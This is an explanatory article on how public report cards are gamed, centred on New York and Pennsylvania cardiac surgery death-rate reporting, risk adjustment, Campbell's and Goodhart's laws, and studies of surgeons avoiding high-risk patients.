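# How public report cards are gamed: cardiac surgery, law schools and AI developer scorecards

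## What is a public report card, and what counts as gaming one?

A public report card is a published comparison of named organisations or people on stated measures of performance. Governments, magazines and campaign groups issue them for hospitals, surgeons, schools and companies. The publishers hope readers will choose better and the organisations listed will try harder. But an organisation can often raise its score without getting better at its work, and doing so is usually called gaming.

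Researchers have studied report cards on cardiac surgery and law schools in unusual depth. New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery (open surgery that routes blood around blocked heart arteries) in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002). U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. AI developer scorecards, which are much newer, grade the companies that build advanced AI systems on their safety practices.

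All of these use indicators, which are single measured items that feed a score, such as deaths after surgery or the median admission-test score of a law school's new students. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines the term more strictly, as statistics that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Deaths after surgery, for example, stand in for how good a surgeon is. Gaming is possible because the number of deaths can change without any change in how good the surgeon is.

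Many report cards publish a composite score, a single number made by weighting several indicators and adding them up. Suppose a law school ranking gives test scores a weight of 20% and library spending 5%. One point on the test-score indicator is then worth as much as four points on the library indicator, regardless of how much either helps students. A dean who knows the weights can work out which spending would improve the school's rank most per dollar.

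### How publication is supposed to help

A published score can improve performance in two ways. Users can choose better providers, or providers can work harder to protect their reputations, which could happen even if no patient read the report card. According to Dranove and colleagues, supporters of hospital report cards cite both. The users are not only patients, since many private insurers and groups of large employers consult published death rates when they decide which hospitals and doctors to include in their networks. Surveys disagree about how much report cards change anyone's decisions. If the surveys that found smaller effects are right, any improvement must come mostly from providers protecting their reputations.

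Choice can also save lives without any surgeon improving. If very sick patients gain more from a good surgeon than healthier patients do, steering the sickest patients to the best hospitals helps them. Dranove and colleagues call this better matching, and it is an argument for report cards.

But on either route, the provider's reward depends on the published number. A hospital that improves its number without improving its care gets the same patients and reputation as one that improves its care, at least until somebody notices.

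### An example with raw death rates

Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients a year. Eighty are low-risk, and 2% of those die. Twenty are high-risk, and 17% of those die. The hospital publishes a raw death rate, which is deaths divided by operations, without adjusting for how sick the patients were. Now suppose its surgeons refuse ten of the high-risk patients and change nothing else.

| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Expected deaths | Raw death rate |
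|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 1.6 + 3.4 = 5.0 | 5.0% |
| After refusing ten | 80 | 10 | 1.6 + 1.7 = 3.3 | about 3.7% |

The rate has fallen by more than a quarter, though no patient has received better care. To get the same fall by improving surgery for all 100 patients, the hospital would have to prevent about 1.3 of its five deaths each year, which is much harder than refusing to operate on ten people.

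The hospital's published rate is 3.7% no matter what happened to the ten patients it turned away. Suppose they went to a better hospital where only 10% of such patients die. Then one of the ten dies on average, and deaths among the original hundred fall from 5 to 4.3. If they instead went without surgery and 25% of them died, deaths among the hundred rise to 5.8. (These two rates are invented too.) The published rate can therefore improve by the same amount whether patients as a group do better or worse, and somebody has to follow the patients the hospital turned away to find out which happened.

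Careful scorers correct for how sick each provider's patients were before treatment. This correction, called risk adjustment, reduces the reward for refusing sicker patients but may not remove it.

### Gaming and reactivity

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), a study of law school rankings that draws on interviews with people at the schools, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder gave an influential definition of gaming as manipulating rules and numbers in ways that are unconnected to the motivation behind them, or that undermine it. Gaming an indicator therefore means raising it without improving the thing it stands for, or while making that thing worse.

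The two wordings differ slightly, in that "manipulating" suggests intent, whereas the version about indicators leaves motive out. Leaving it out is mostly an advantage for anyone working with hospital records, because the records don't show a surgeon's motives, but it also means that some innocent behaviour will count as gaming.

Gaming is one form of what Espeland and Sauder call reactivity, people's tendency to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Research methodologists had long treated reactivity as a nuisance that spoils data, but Espeland and Sauder studied it in its own right and proposed two mechanisms behind it. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a slip in the ranking can send good applicants elsewhere, and the school then becomes as weak as its rank implied. The other is commensuration, which means putting unlike qualities on a common scale. Two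 schools with different strengths are ranked 34th and 41st, and people start to act on a gap they might never have seen before.

Reactivity carries no verdict. A hospital that reads its bad score and fixes its infection problem is reacting as well.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two short "laws" from the 1970s turn up in nearly every discussion of gaming. The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated his in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to damage the very activity it was supposed to track. Campbell himself counted this as two laws, and it does make two separate claims, that the indicator becomes less reliable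 and that the activity it measures gets worse.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. In one example, Chicago officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and very few with the census, yet people in the region trusted the census figures and suspected the vote count. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while nobody had bothered to corrupt the census because until recently it hadn't been used for political decisions.

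He also argued that evaluators should judge policies and programmes and refuse to judge individual people, partly because administrators who see their careers at stake can sabotage the evaluation and will try to. This argument bears directly on report cards for named surgeons.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, came to his law through monetary policy. Around 1970, he and a colleague found what looked like a stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy and variables such as incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this work to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. Banks then competed hard for deposits by offering better interest rates, the money supply shot up, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years (Goodhart 1997, *Whither Now?*). The relationship held for a narrower measure of money. Goodhart noticed that in most developed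 countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into a footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. The standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, is that a regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his 1997 memoir, he wrote that the regularity "will collapse". Because the law began, by his own description, as a joke, the version with "tend to" is safer.

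A third wording is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 about audits of British universities. A first-person account of the law's origins, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), credits her with the restatement and says the original rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The two laws overlap but differ in scope. In the example of the imaginary hospital, Goodhart's law covers the death rate, which is now a less informative measure of the surgery. Campbell's law covers that and the ten patients as well. Neither man gave a way to calculate how much damage to expect, or whether it would outweigh the real improvement that a score brings about. Campbell also named exceptions, including the American cost-of-living index, which seemed to him relatively immune. So citing the laws doesn't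 settle whether a particular report card does more harm than good, and someone has to study its effects to find out.

### Five responses to a score

People who face a score can respond by doing the work better. They can also pick easier cases (selection), relabel the cases they have, send in false or misleading figures (misreporting), or move time and money from unmeasured work to measured work. Campbell collected examples of the last four responses.

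Staff at one employment office practiced selection when they were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs. They concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as creaming. The imaginary surgeons above did the same with patients.

The medical form of relabelling is upcoding, in which a hospital records its patients as sicker than before, or as sicker than they are. Upcoding does not change a raw death rate, but it improves a risk-adjusted one, because recording patients as sicker raises the number of expected deaths and makes the actual number look better by comparison. Police forces have relabelled in the other direction. Campbell reports that during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, they downgraded offences to less serious categories, and crime appeared to fall.

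His examples of misreporting also came from policing. Some American departments were under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solve. Officers left complaints out of the records or recorded them only after solving the case, which was hard to check because there was no independent record of complaints. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who documented the practice, believed that many of the burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

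Moving effort towards measured work can look innocent. When an employment office judged its staff by how many cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did applicants little good, though they reported the number of interviews truthfully.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Of these five responses, only misreporting is always dishonest, while upcoding can be honest or dishonest. If a hospital has been careless for years about recording diabetes and starts recording every case, its records become more accurate, and its adjusted score still improves. Inventing cases is fraud, but the published data show a rise in recorded diabetes either way.

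Selection and the shifting of effort require no false statements, but they can do more harm than lying. Hiding a death misleads the public but doesn't cause the death. If a hospital instead turns away ten people who need surgery, more patients may die, even though every figure it publishes is accurate. Gaming therefore includes more than cheating, and an audit of the figures may miss the most harmful kinds.

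Selecting patients isn't always bad, either. A surgeon who declines to operate on a frail 85-year-old may be protecting her death rate, or may rightly think the operation would kill him, or both, and she may not be sure herself. Dranove and colleagues point out that shifting surgery from sicker to healthier patients harms society if the sicker ones benefit most from it, but could help if surgeons had been operating too readily on the very sick. Whether the refusals count as gaming therefore depends on which patients benefit from surgery, which the report card doesn't show.

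Sometimes people dispute what an indicator was for. In Texarkana, in the American South, a school programme paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Campbell writes that most people found this scandalous, but that people had not yet agreed whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests. He thought achievement tests may work well when teachers aim at general competence, but lose their value when the score becomes the aim. An outside evaluator uncovered what the contractors had done, and in a later project of the same kind in Seattle, the teachers' union monitored the contractors. Campbell wanted researchers to study how such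 monitors discover abuses and to build those checks into the system.

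## How were heart surgeons scored, and why could the score punish them for taking sick patients?

In the late 1980s, New York's health commissioner noticed that death rates after heart surgery varied widely between hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. The raw figures couldn't show whether hospitals with higher death rates gave worse care or had sicker patients. So in 1989 the state's Department of Health set up a system to collect clinical details on patients as well as their deaths.

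The federal government had been publishing hospital death rates since 1986, but it based them on standard discharge records, which contain less clinical detail. Dranove and colleagues note that before 1994, only New York and Pennsylvania had mandatory public report cards based on fuller clinical data.

New York released its first hospital figures in December 1990. The New York Times received them with the hospitals identified only by number, and the names came out the next day. Newspapers printed hospital rankings on their front pages. In *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) gave the department's side and complained that the early coverage made gaps of a few tenths of a percentage point look important when they had no statistical or clinical significance.

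The surgeons' names became public after the newspaper Newsday sued for the figures under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The department argued against releasing them because a surgeon does so few operations in a year that the death rate would swing widely and readers could easily misread it. The department lost, and Newsday published the figures in December 1991. Doctors were furious, and the state's Cardiac Advisory Committee, a panel of heart specialists, voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals hide surgeons' identities in the data they submitted.

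The department wanted to keep surgeons' names in its own data, partly because earlier research in New York had shown that surgeons who operated more often lost a smaller share of their patients. In 1992 the two sides compromised. The state would pool each surgeon's results from the last three years and publish a name only if the surgeon had done at least 200 operations at a single hospital in that time.

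Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons together in November 1992, without needing a lawsuit. The publisher was the Pennsylvania Health Care Cost Containment Council (PHC4), which the state legislature had created in 1986, according to *Sunshine Is the Best Disinfectant*. The membership list in PHC4's *Pennsylvania's Guide to Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery 1994-1995* (1998) includes people from business, trade unions and insurance. Relias Media's *How many patients really use quality report cards?* reports that the council sent the guide to hospitals, surgeons, public libraries, business groups, legislators and the media, and gave free copies to anyone who asked.

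### From forty risk factors to one number

For each bypass patient, a New York hospital reports who operated, whether the patient died, and whether the patient had any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*). At first the state counted only deaths in hospital. It later added deaths after discharge but within 30 days of surgery, because patients had begun to go home sooner. The state also compares a sample of the data with patients' medical records, which can catch some upcoding (reporting patients as sicker than they were).

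Statisticians then use logistic regression, a method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, to work out how strongly each factor predicts death. The model gives each factor a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a patient, and converts the sum into a probability of death. PHC4's *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (1998) describes the same type of model for Pennsylvania.

*A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* (McAllister, Ludman and colleagues, 2016) calculates the risk for one patient. The model is for angioplasty, which opens a blocked heart artery from inside with a catheter, but the arithmetic is the same as for heart surgery. Every patient starts at −6.089. A 75-year-old man gets 0.724 for being about ten years older than average, 1.528 for his diabetes and the urgency of his procedure, and −0.163 because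 age and diabetes together are less dangerous than their separate weights imply. His total is −4.0, which the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁴) converts to a 1.8% chance of dying within 30 days.

Adding up these probabilities over all of a surgeon's patients gives the expected deaths, the number who would have died if the surgeon's results had matched those of the state as a whole. The published score follows from that:

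risk-adjusted mortality rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

A surgeon with exactly as many deaths as expected gets the state average, however sick or healthy her patients are. These are some of the hospital figures for 2015 from the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018):

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Raw death rate | Expected rate | Risk-adjusted rate | 95% confidence interval |
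|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14% | 2.28% | 2.14% | 0.92–4.22% |
| Bellevue | 113 | 2 | 1.77% | 0.95% | 2.89% | 0.32–10.42% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60–27.43% |
| Whole state | 8,356 | 130 | 1.56% | | | |

Maimonides lost a larger share of its patients than Bellevue did, but its patients were much sicker, so its adjusted rate was lower. The confidence interval is the range in which the adjusted rate could plausibly lie, allowing for chance. The state treats a hospital as better or worse than average only if the whole range is below or above 1.56%. By that test, Maimonides and Bellevue were both average, and University Hospital in Brooklyn was the only one of the 38 hospitals that was not.

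Surgeons might still want to turn away very sick patients, even though risk adjustment raises a surgeon's expected death count for each one accepted. Dranove and colleagues, who found that bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients, give three reasons why.

### Doctors see risks that the model leaves out

Statisticians can adjust only for what hospitals record. If the record shows only that a patient has diabetes, the model treats mild and severe cases the same, but a surgeon who examines the patient can tell them apart.

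Suppose a surgeon has 100 cases, 3 expected deaths and 3 actual deaths, in a state where the average death rate is 3%. Her adjusted rate is also 3%. Ten more patients then need surgery. The model gives each of them a 10% risk of dying, but she can see that the true risk is 25%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Expected deaths | Actual deaths, on average | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
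| She declines all ten | 3 | 3 | 3 ÷ 3 × 3% = 3% |
| She operates on all ten | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 5.5 ÷ 4 × 3% = about 4.1% |

Now suppose that, on average, four of the ten patients would die without surgery and 2.5 would die with it. Operating then saves 1.5 lives but raises her published death rate by more than a third. If she declines, the four deaths don't count toward her score.

The surgeon is penalized because the model put the risk at 10% when it was actually 25%. If the model had put it at 25%, her expected deaths would also have risen to 5.5 and her rate would have stayed at 3%. So a surgeon of average skill can take very sick patients without penalty, on average, as long as the model estimates their risk correctly.

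The gap can also work in her favour. Ten patients with a 10% risk on paper and a true risk of 5% would bring her rate down to about 2.6%. A surgeon who cares about her score therefore has a reason to look for patients who are healthier than their records suggest and to avoid those who are sicker.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often surgeons can spot such patients, which we can't tell from the example. But the New York State Department of Health accepts that its data don't always show the full risk for at least one group, patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. These patients are at extremely high risk, and the department began leaving them out of the published rates in 2006.

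### Weak surgeons can hide among healthy patients

A surgeon can gain from avoiding very sick patients even if she knows nothing about them that the statisticians don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good surgeon loses 1% of her healthy patients and 10% of her very sick ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1.2% and 16%. If each operates on 200 healthy patients, the good surgeon has 2 deaths on average and the weak one has 2.4, a difference too small to tell from luck. If half of the 200 are very sick, the good surgeon has 11 deaths on average and the weak one has about 17. The weak surgeon can therefore look nearly average by operating only on healthy patients.

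She would go undetected even with a perfect risk model, because it would predict how many healthy patients an average surgeon loses, and she would lose about that many.

This argument holds only if skill matters more for sick patients than for healthy ones. Dranove and colleagues think it does but call their evidence circumstantial. They cite a finding that sick patients are more willing to pay and travel for a high-quality provider, which suggests they have more to gain from one.

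If the assumption is right, though, the patients the weak surgeon turns away may benefit from being matched with good surgeons, who have less to fear from taking them. Whether or not they benefit, readers of the report card can no longer tell which surgeon is weak.

### A few chance deaths can ruin a reputation

A surgeon of average skill who does 100 operations, each with a 3% risk of death, can expect three deaths. The actual number depends on luck, and the chance of six or more is about 8%. Six deaths would give her a published rate of 6%, double the state average. Out of 100 such surgeons, all equally good, about eight would have a rate at least that bad and about five would have no deaths.

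The actual rates of 614 surgeons in five states' reports ranged from 0% to almost 17%, with a median of 1.22%, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*. Some of that spread must reflect skill, but small numbers of operations would produce a good deal of it even if all surgeons were equally skilled. Mount Sinai, which runs hospitals on the list, attributes most of the movement in New York's table to chance.

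New York's 200-operation rule greatly reduces the effect of chance. With 200 operations at the same 3% risk, the chance that an average surgeon's rate reaches double the state average falls from about 8% to about 2%. The drawback is that an unlucky run of deaths stays in her published rate for three years.

Dranove and colleagues argue that a few unlucky deaths that put a surgeon at the bottom of the table can do catastrophic damage to her reputation, while an equally lucky year helps it much less. If a good year helped as much as a bad year hurt, luck alone wouldn't make anyone refuse a patient.

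Sick patients also make a surgeon's score less predictable. Suppose a surgeon with three expected and three actual deaths considers one more patient, whose risk of dying the model correctly puts at 20%. If the patient lives, her rate falls from 3% to about 2.8%. If the patient dies, it rises to 3.75%. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average 3%, so the formula is fair to her. But if the possible rise worries her more than the likely fall appeals to her, she will decline. A patient with a 3% risk adds little uncertainty because he will almost certainly live.

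This explanation best fits a surgeon who weighs patients one at a time. Over a whole year, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is steadier when more deaths are expected. The score of a surgeon who specialises in high-risk cases therefore depends less on luck than that of one who does the same number of operations on healthier patients, provided the model estimates her patients' risk correctly.

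The fear of a bad score has some basis, although studies disagree about whether patients leave hospitals with high death rates. Chassin and colleagues found no movement of patients away from New York's high-mortality hospitals between 1989 and 1993. Cutler and colleagues, using data from 1991 to 1999, found that a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, roughly a tenth of the average hospital's volume, in the year after the state first flagged it for high mortality. In Massachusetts, which also publishes death rates, one heart surgery programme had to stop operating for a time after the state's reports marked it as a high-mortality outlier in several consecutive years (*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*). Bad luck can affect a named surgeon's score more than a hospital's because the surgeon has fewer cases. *Cardiac Surgery Report Cards*, a review and statistical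 critique, warns that surgeons may avoid high-risk cases, especially when the reports give individual results.

### What a better risk model can and cannot fix

Better models can help most with the risks that doctors see and statisticians don't. Some of the errors come from outdated weights in the models. UK auditors kept using an angioplasty model built on patients from 2001 to 2003, and when McAllister and colleagues tested it against newer data, it consistently overestimated risk. Their replacement model fixed this. New York largely avoids the problem because it chooses its risk factors afresh each year.

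Missing information is a harder problem. The new British model does well on the usual test. When a patient who died and a patient who survived are picked at random, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it leaves out how well the heart pumps, because that measurement was missing for half of all patients and two-thirds of the most urgent ones. Doctors often don't know it when they start an emergency procedure.

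McAllister and colleagues checked how much accuracy their model lost by omitting the measurement. Adding it raised the 85% figure by less than half a percentage point. But a badly weakened heart multiplied the odds of death by about 5.3 among patients who had the measurement, and by about 2.2 when the researchers statistically estimated the missing values. A model can therefore rank patients very well overall and still be badly wrong about the patient a doctor is deciding whether to treat, so high accuracy doesn't show that the incentive to refuse that patient has gone.

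No model can identify a weak surgeon who operates only on healthy patients. She can be detected only if she treats sicker patients, or if someone publishes her mix of patients beside her death rate and readers pay attention to it. New York publishes each hospital's expected death rate, so readers can at least see which hospitals have the healthiest patients.

A model also can't remove luck, because a patient with a correctly estimated 3% risk either lives or dies. Larger numbers of patients help, and so do confidence intervals if people read them. But pooling more years of data makes the figures older, and they already come out late. New York released its 1999 hospital data in September 2002. Another option is to score doctors in groups. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) described two purchasing groups and two Californian health plans that did this to avoid small samples. Group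 scores are less noisy, but a patient can't use them to choose between two surgeons in the same group.

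## Did surgeons turn away high-risk patients, and were patients worse off?

Once their patients' death rates became public, surgeons had good reasons to avoid very sick patients, but that doesn't show that they did. The simplest way to find out was to ask them.

### What doctors said

In 1995, Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiac surgeons and cardiologists for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients who needed a bypass.

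Other researchers have overstated the first answer. Dranove and colleagues, for instance, write that 63% of surgeons accepted only healthier candidates. But a surgeon who is less willing to take very sick patients may still take most of them.

Every surgeon and 82% of the cardiologists knew of the state's guide to bypass surgery. But only 10% of the doctors who knew of it thought its death rates were very important for judging a surgeon, and 87% of the cardiologists said it had little or no influence on their referrals. Surgeons had apparently become wary of a score that the doctors who sent them patients mostly ignored, which is a little puzzling. They may have worried more about newspapers or their own hospital's managers than about losing referrals, but the doctors' answers don't show whether they did.

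These percentages have several weaknesses as evidence. Nobody asked the same doctors before publication began, or doctors in a state without report cards. "Less willing" could mean one refusal a year or twenty. Many of the doctors also disliked the guide and thus had a motive to say that it hurt patients. In the survey, 79% listed inadequate risk adjustment among its most important limitations, and 53% listed the unreliability of the data that hospitals and surgeons supplied.

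Surgeons also have a motive to deny turning patients away, because it is embarrassing to admit refusing a patient to protect one's own record. Anonymity makes this easier to admit, but it doesn't stop surgeons from exaggerating. Burack, Impellizzeri and colleagues (1999), in *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, sent an anonymous survey about the state's reporting system to all 150 cardiac surgeons in New York in 1997.

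The cardiologists' answers are a partial check on the surgeons', since cardiologists were describing other people's refusals and had less reason to be embarrassed. But neither group could say what happened to the patients. A patient refused by two surgeons may have been accepted by a third after a few worrying weeks, and the third may have been the best of them. To find out whether patients were worse off, researchers had to look at their records.

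### Did the sickest New Yorkers go elsewhere?

If New York's surgeons were refusing sick patients, some of those patients should have sought surgery in other states. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) looked for them at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart surgery centre in Ohio, and concluded that more high-risk bypass patients were leaving New York after the state began publishing death rates.

Two years later, Peterson and colleagues (1998) at Duke University came to the opposite conclusion about access, using national data from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that they found no evidence of reduced access to bypass surgery. The share of New York's bypass patients who had surgery out of state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and New Yorkers who had a heart attack became more likely to get a bypass.

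The two studies differ mainly in whom they counted. Omoigui's group counted New Yorkers who went to one famous hospital. Those patients might have come because surgeons at home had refused them or because the hospital's reputation was growing, and the group couldn't tell from one hospital's patients how many New Yorkers stayed in the state. Peterson's group could count everyone in Medicare, wherever they had surgery, so their study is a much better guide to the total number of people leaving.

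But the total can fall while more of the sickest patients leave. Suppose 1,000 New Yorkers a year have a bypass and 100 of them are very sick. (The split by sickness is invented.)

| | All patients who leave the state | Very sick patients who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| After publication | 113 of 1,000 (11.3%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Both groups of researchers would be right in this example. The same problem affects the finding that heart attack patients were getting more bypasses, because all the extra operations could have gone to the healthier patients. Testing this meant separating sick patients from healthy ones and including those who never had surgery.

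### Why Dranove and colleagues started with heart attacks

Dranove and colleagues collected Medicare records for about 1.77 million people who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had an operation. They also collected records for about 970,000 people who had bypass surgery in those years, many of whom had not had a heart attack.

Heart attack patients are a useful comparison because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. Most bypass operations are planned, which gives surgeons time to refuse a patient. But a heart attack is an emergency, and people who survive the first minutes are generally admitted to hospital, nearly always the first one they reach. If New York's bypass patients became healthier while its heart attack patients did not, doctors had probably changed whom they operated on.

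The researchers measured how sick patients were by what Medicare had paid for their hospital care in the year before they entered the study, and separately by how many days they had spent in hospital that year. Surgeons can't improve their scores by changing the previous year's hospital bills, so upcoding doesn't affect these measures. But they are crude. About 71% of heart attack patients had no hospital bills in the previous year, and the measures treat them all as equally healthy.

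The researchers then compared how patients changed in New York and Pennsylvania with how they changed in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. The raw averages already show the main result. These are previous-year hospital costs per patient, adjusted for inflation:

| | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart attack patients** | | | |
| New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
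| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |
| All other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| **Bypass patients** | | | |
| New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| All other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere. But bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards, by about seven percentage points relative to the rest of the country and about five relative to the three nearby states.

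The full analysis, which uses all eight years and adjusts for hospital characteristics such as size and ownership, estimates that bypass patients' sickness fell by between 3.7% and 5.3%. The figure depends on the measure of sickness and on whether New York's report cards are counted as starting in 1991, when only hospitals' scores were officially out, or in 1993, after the state had added surgeons' scores. (The 2002 working paper gave a lower estimate of 2.4%, which some accounts still repeat.) The researchers found no such fall among heart attack patients.

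The argument assumes that report cards didn't change who went to hospital with a heart attack, and that these patients are a relevant group to study. Both assumptions look fairly safe. Dranove and colleagues found no sign that the rate of heart attacks among people over 65 moved differently in the two states, and 16% of elderly heart attack patients had a bypass in 1994. But only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had had a heart attack, so the study's findings about patients' health leave out most of the people who might need the operation.

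The other assumption, which is much harder to check, is that nothing else was changing cardiac care in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. With only two states, one or two unrelated developments, such as a change in how local hospitals treated heart disease, could produce a difference that looks like an effect of report cards.

### Surgeons operated on more healthy people

A surgeon's patients can become healthier on average because she turns away sick people or because she operates on more healthy ones. Most accounts of the study emphasise surgeons turning sick patients away, but its main results point more to extra operations on healthy patients.

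An elderly heart attack patient had, on average, a 13.1% chance of getting a bypass within a year. Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards raised this by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on which start date they use. All of the increase went to patients who had not been in hospital in the previous year, and the estimated change for those who had was close to zero. So when the comparison is with the whole country, report cards barely changed sicker heart attack patients' chances of getting a bypass.

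When the comparison is only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, however, the chance of a bypass rose by about one percentage point for healthier patients and fell by about one point for sicker ones. Sicker patients had only a 9.1% chance to begin with, so their chance fell by roughly a tenth.

It is unclear which comparison is more reliable. Judging by the table of hospital costs, the three nearby states are more like New York and Pennsylvania, so they may better indicate what would have happened there without report cards. But with only three states, something peculiar to one of them could distort the result.

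There is a further hint that surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania avoided the sickest patients, though they may have kept operating on others who had recently been in hospital. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before and then got a bypass, previous-year costs rose by only 5.8% in those two states between 1990 and 1994, compared with 10.4% in the three nearby states and 13.9% in the rest of the country.

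Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who had an angioplasty within a year fell by 1.5 or 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 8.8%. (Healthier patients had fewer as well, but that fall could easily have been chance.) The fall among sicker patients is surprising because patients turned away by surgeons might be expected to get an angioplasty instead. Doctors also had no direct reason to cut back on angioplasty, since the bypass report cards didn't count deaths after it.

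Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals responded to the report cards with broad changes in management and patient care, which made doctors more cautious about every invasive procedure. This is possible, but they didn't observe it. They did find that treatment slowed down, with fewer patients having a bypass, an angioplasty or even a diagnostic catheterization (an examination of the heart's arteries through a thin tube) within a day of reaching hospital. This is consistent with doctors taking longer to decide whom to treat and where to send them.

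### Were the sickest patients worse off?

By the study's estimates, sicker patients in the two states did worse. The clearest result was for heart failure, in which a damaged heart no longer pumps enough blood. In the main comparison, report cards raised by about 2.1 percentage points the share of sicker heart attack patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year, while the share among healthier patients fell by 0.2 points. For comparison, 9.4% of all elderly heart attack patients came back with heart failure in 1994.

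Second heart attacks also became more common among sicker patients, by about 0.4 percentage points. Hospital spending in the year after the heart attack rose by about 4% on average. Sicker patients' costs rose too, even though they had fewer angioplasties and no more bypasses than before. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients and society worse off in these years, because Medicare was paying more for worse results.

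The study's evidence on deaths is much weaker and does not prove that report cards increased them. About a third of elderly heart attack patients died within a year. The researchers estimate that report cards raised this by 0.45 percentage points, but that could be due to chance. For sicker patients, the estimated increase is 0.8 points and statistically significant if New York's report cards are treated as starting in 1993, but less than half that and not significant if they are treated as starting in 1991.

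Earlier studies that found patients doing better had looked only at bypass patients. When Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on that group alone, they got roughly the same result, with deaths within a year of surgery falling by about one percentage point. They think this happened because surgeons were operating on healthier people. Their analysis doesn't settle whether that explains the whole fall in New York's death rate, but it does show how much the results depend on which patients researchers count.

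### How solid is the harm?

Dranove and colleagues tested their results in two ways that matter here. They repeated the analysis with only the three nearby states for comparison. They also allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have been on a different path from the rest of the country all along, by adding a separate straight-line trend for the two states. These are the estimated effects on returning to hospital with heart failure, in percentage points, counting New York's report cards from 1991:

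| Comparison | Healthier patients | Sicker patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other states | −0.2 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey only | 0.0 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| All other states, with a separate trend | −0.6 | +1.6 | 0.0 |

The harm to sicker patients gets smaller but still appears in both tests. With the separate trend, however, the average effect on heart failure across all patients disappears, and the share of all patients who returned with a second heart attack falls slightly.

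One defense of the original result is that adding a straight-line trend can hide a real effect, because the trend looks a lot like a policy that starts partway through and stays in place. Dranove and colleagues make this point about some of their other estimates. But the same similarity makes it hard to distinguish the effect of report cards from a gradual change that was already under way, and the claim that patients on average did worse depends on which it was.

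The figures for sicker patients have a different problem. They rest on the assumption that, without report cards, a recent hospital stay would have raised the risk of heart failure by the same amount in every state and every year. If sicker patients in New York and Pennsylvania had already done unusually badly compared with healthier ones before report cards were published, the figures would wrongly include that gap in the report cards' effect.

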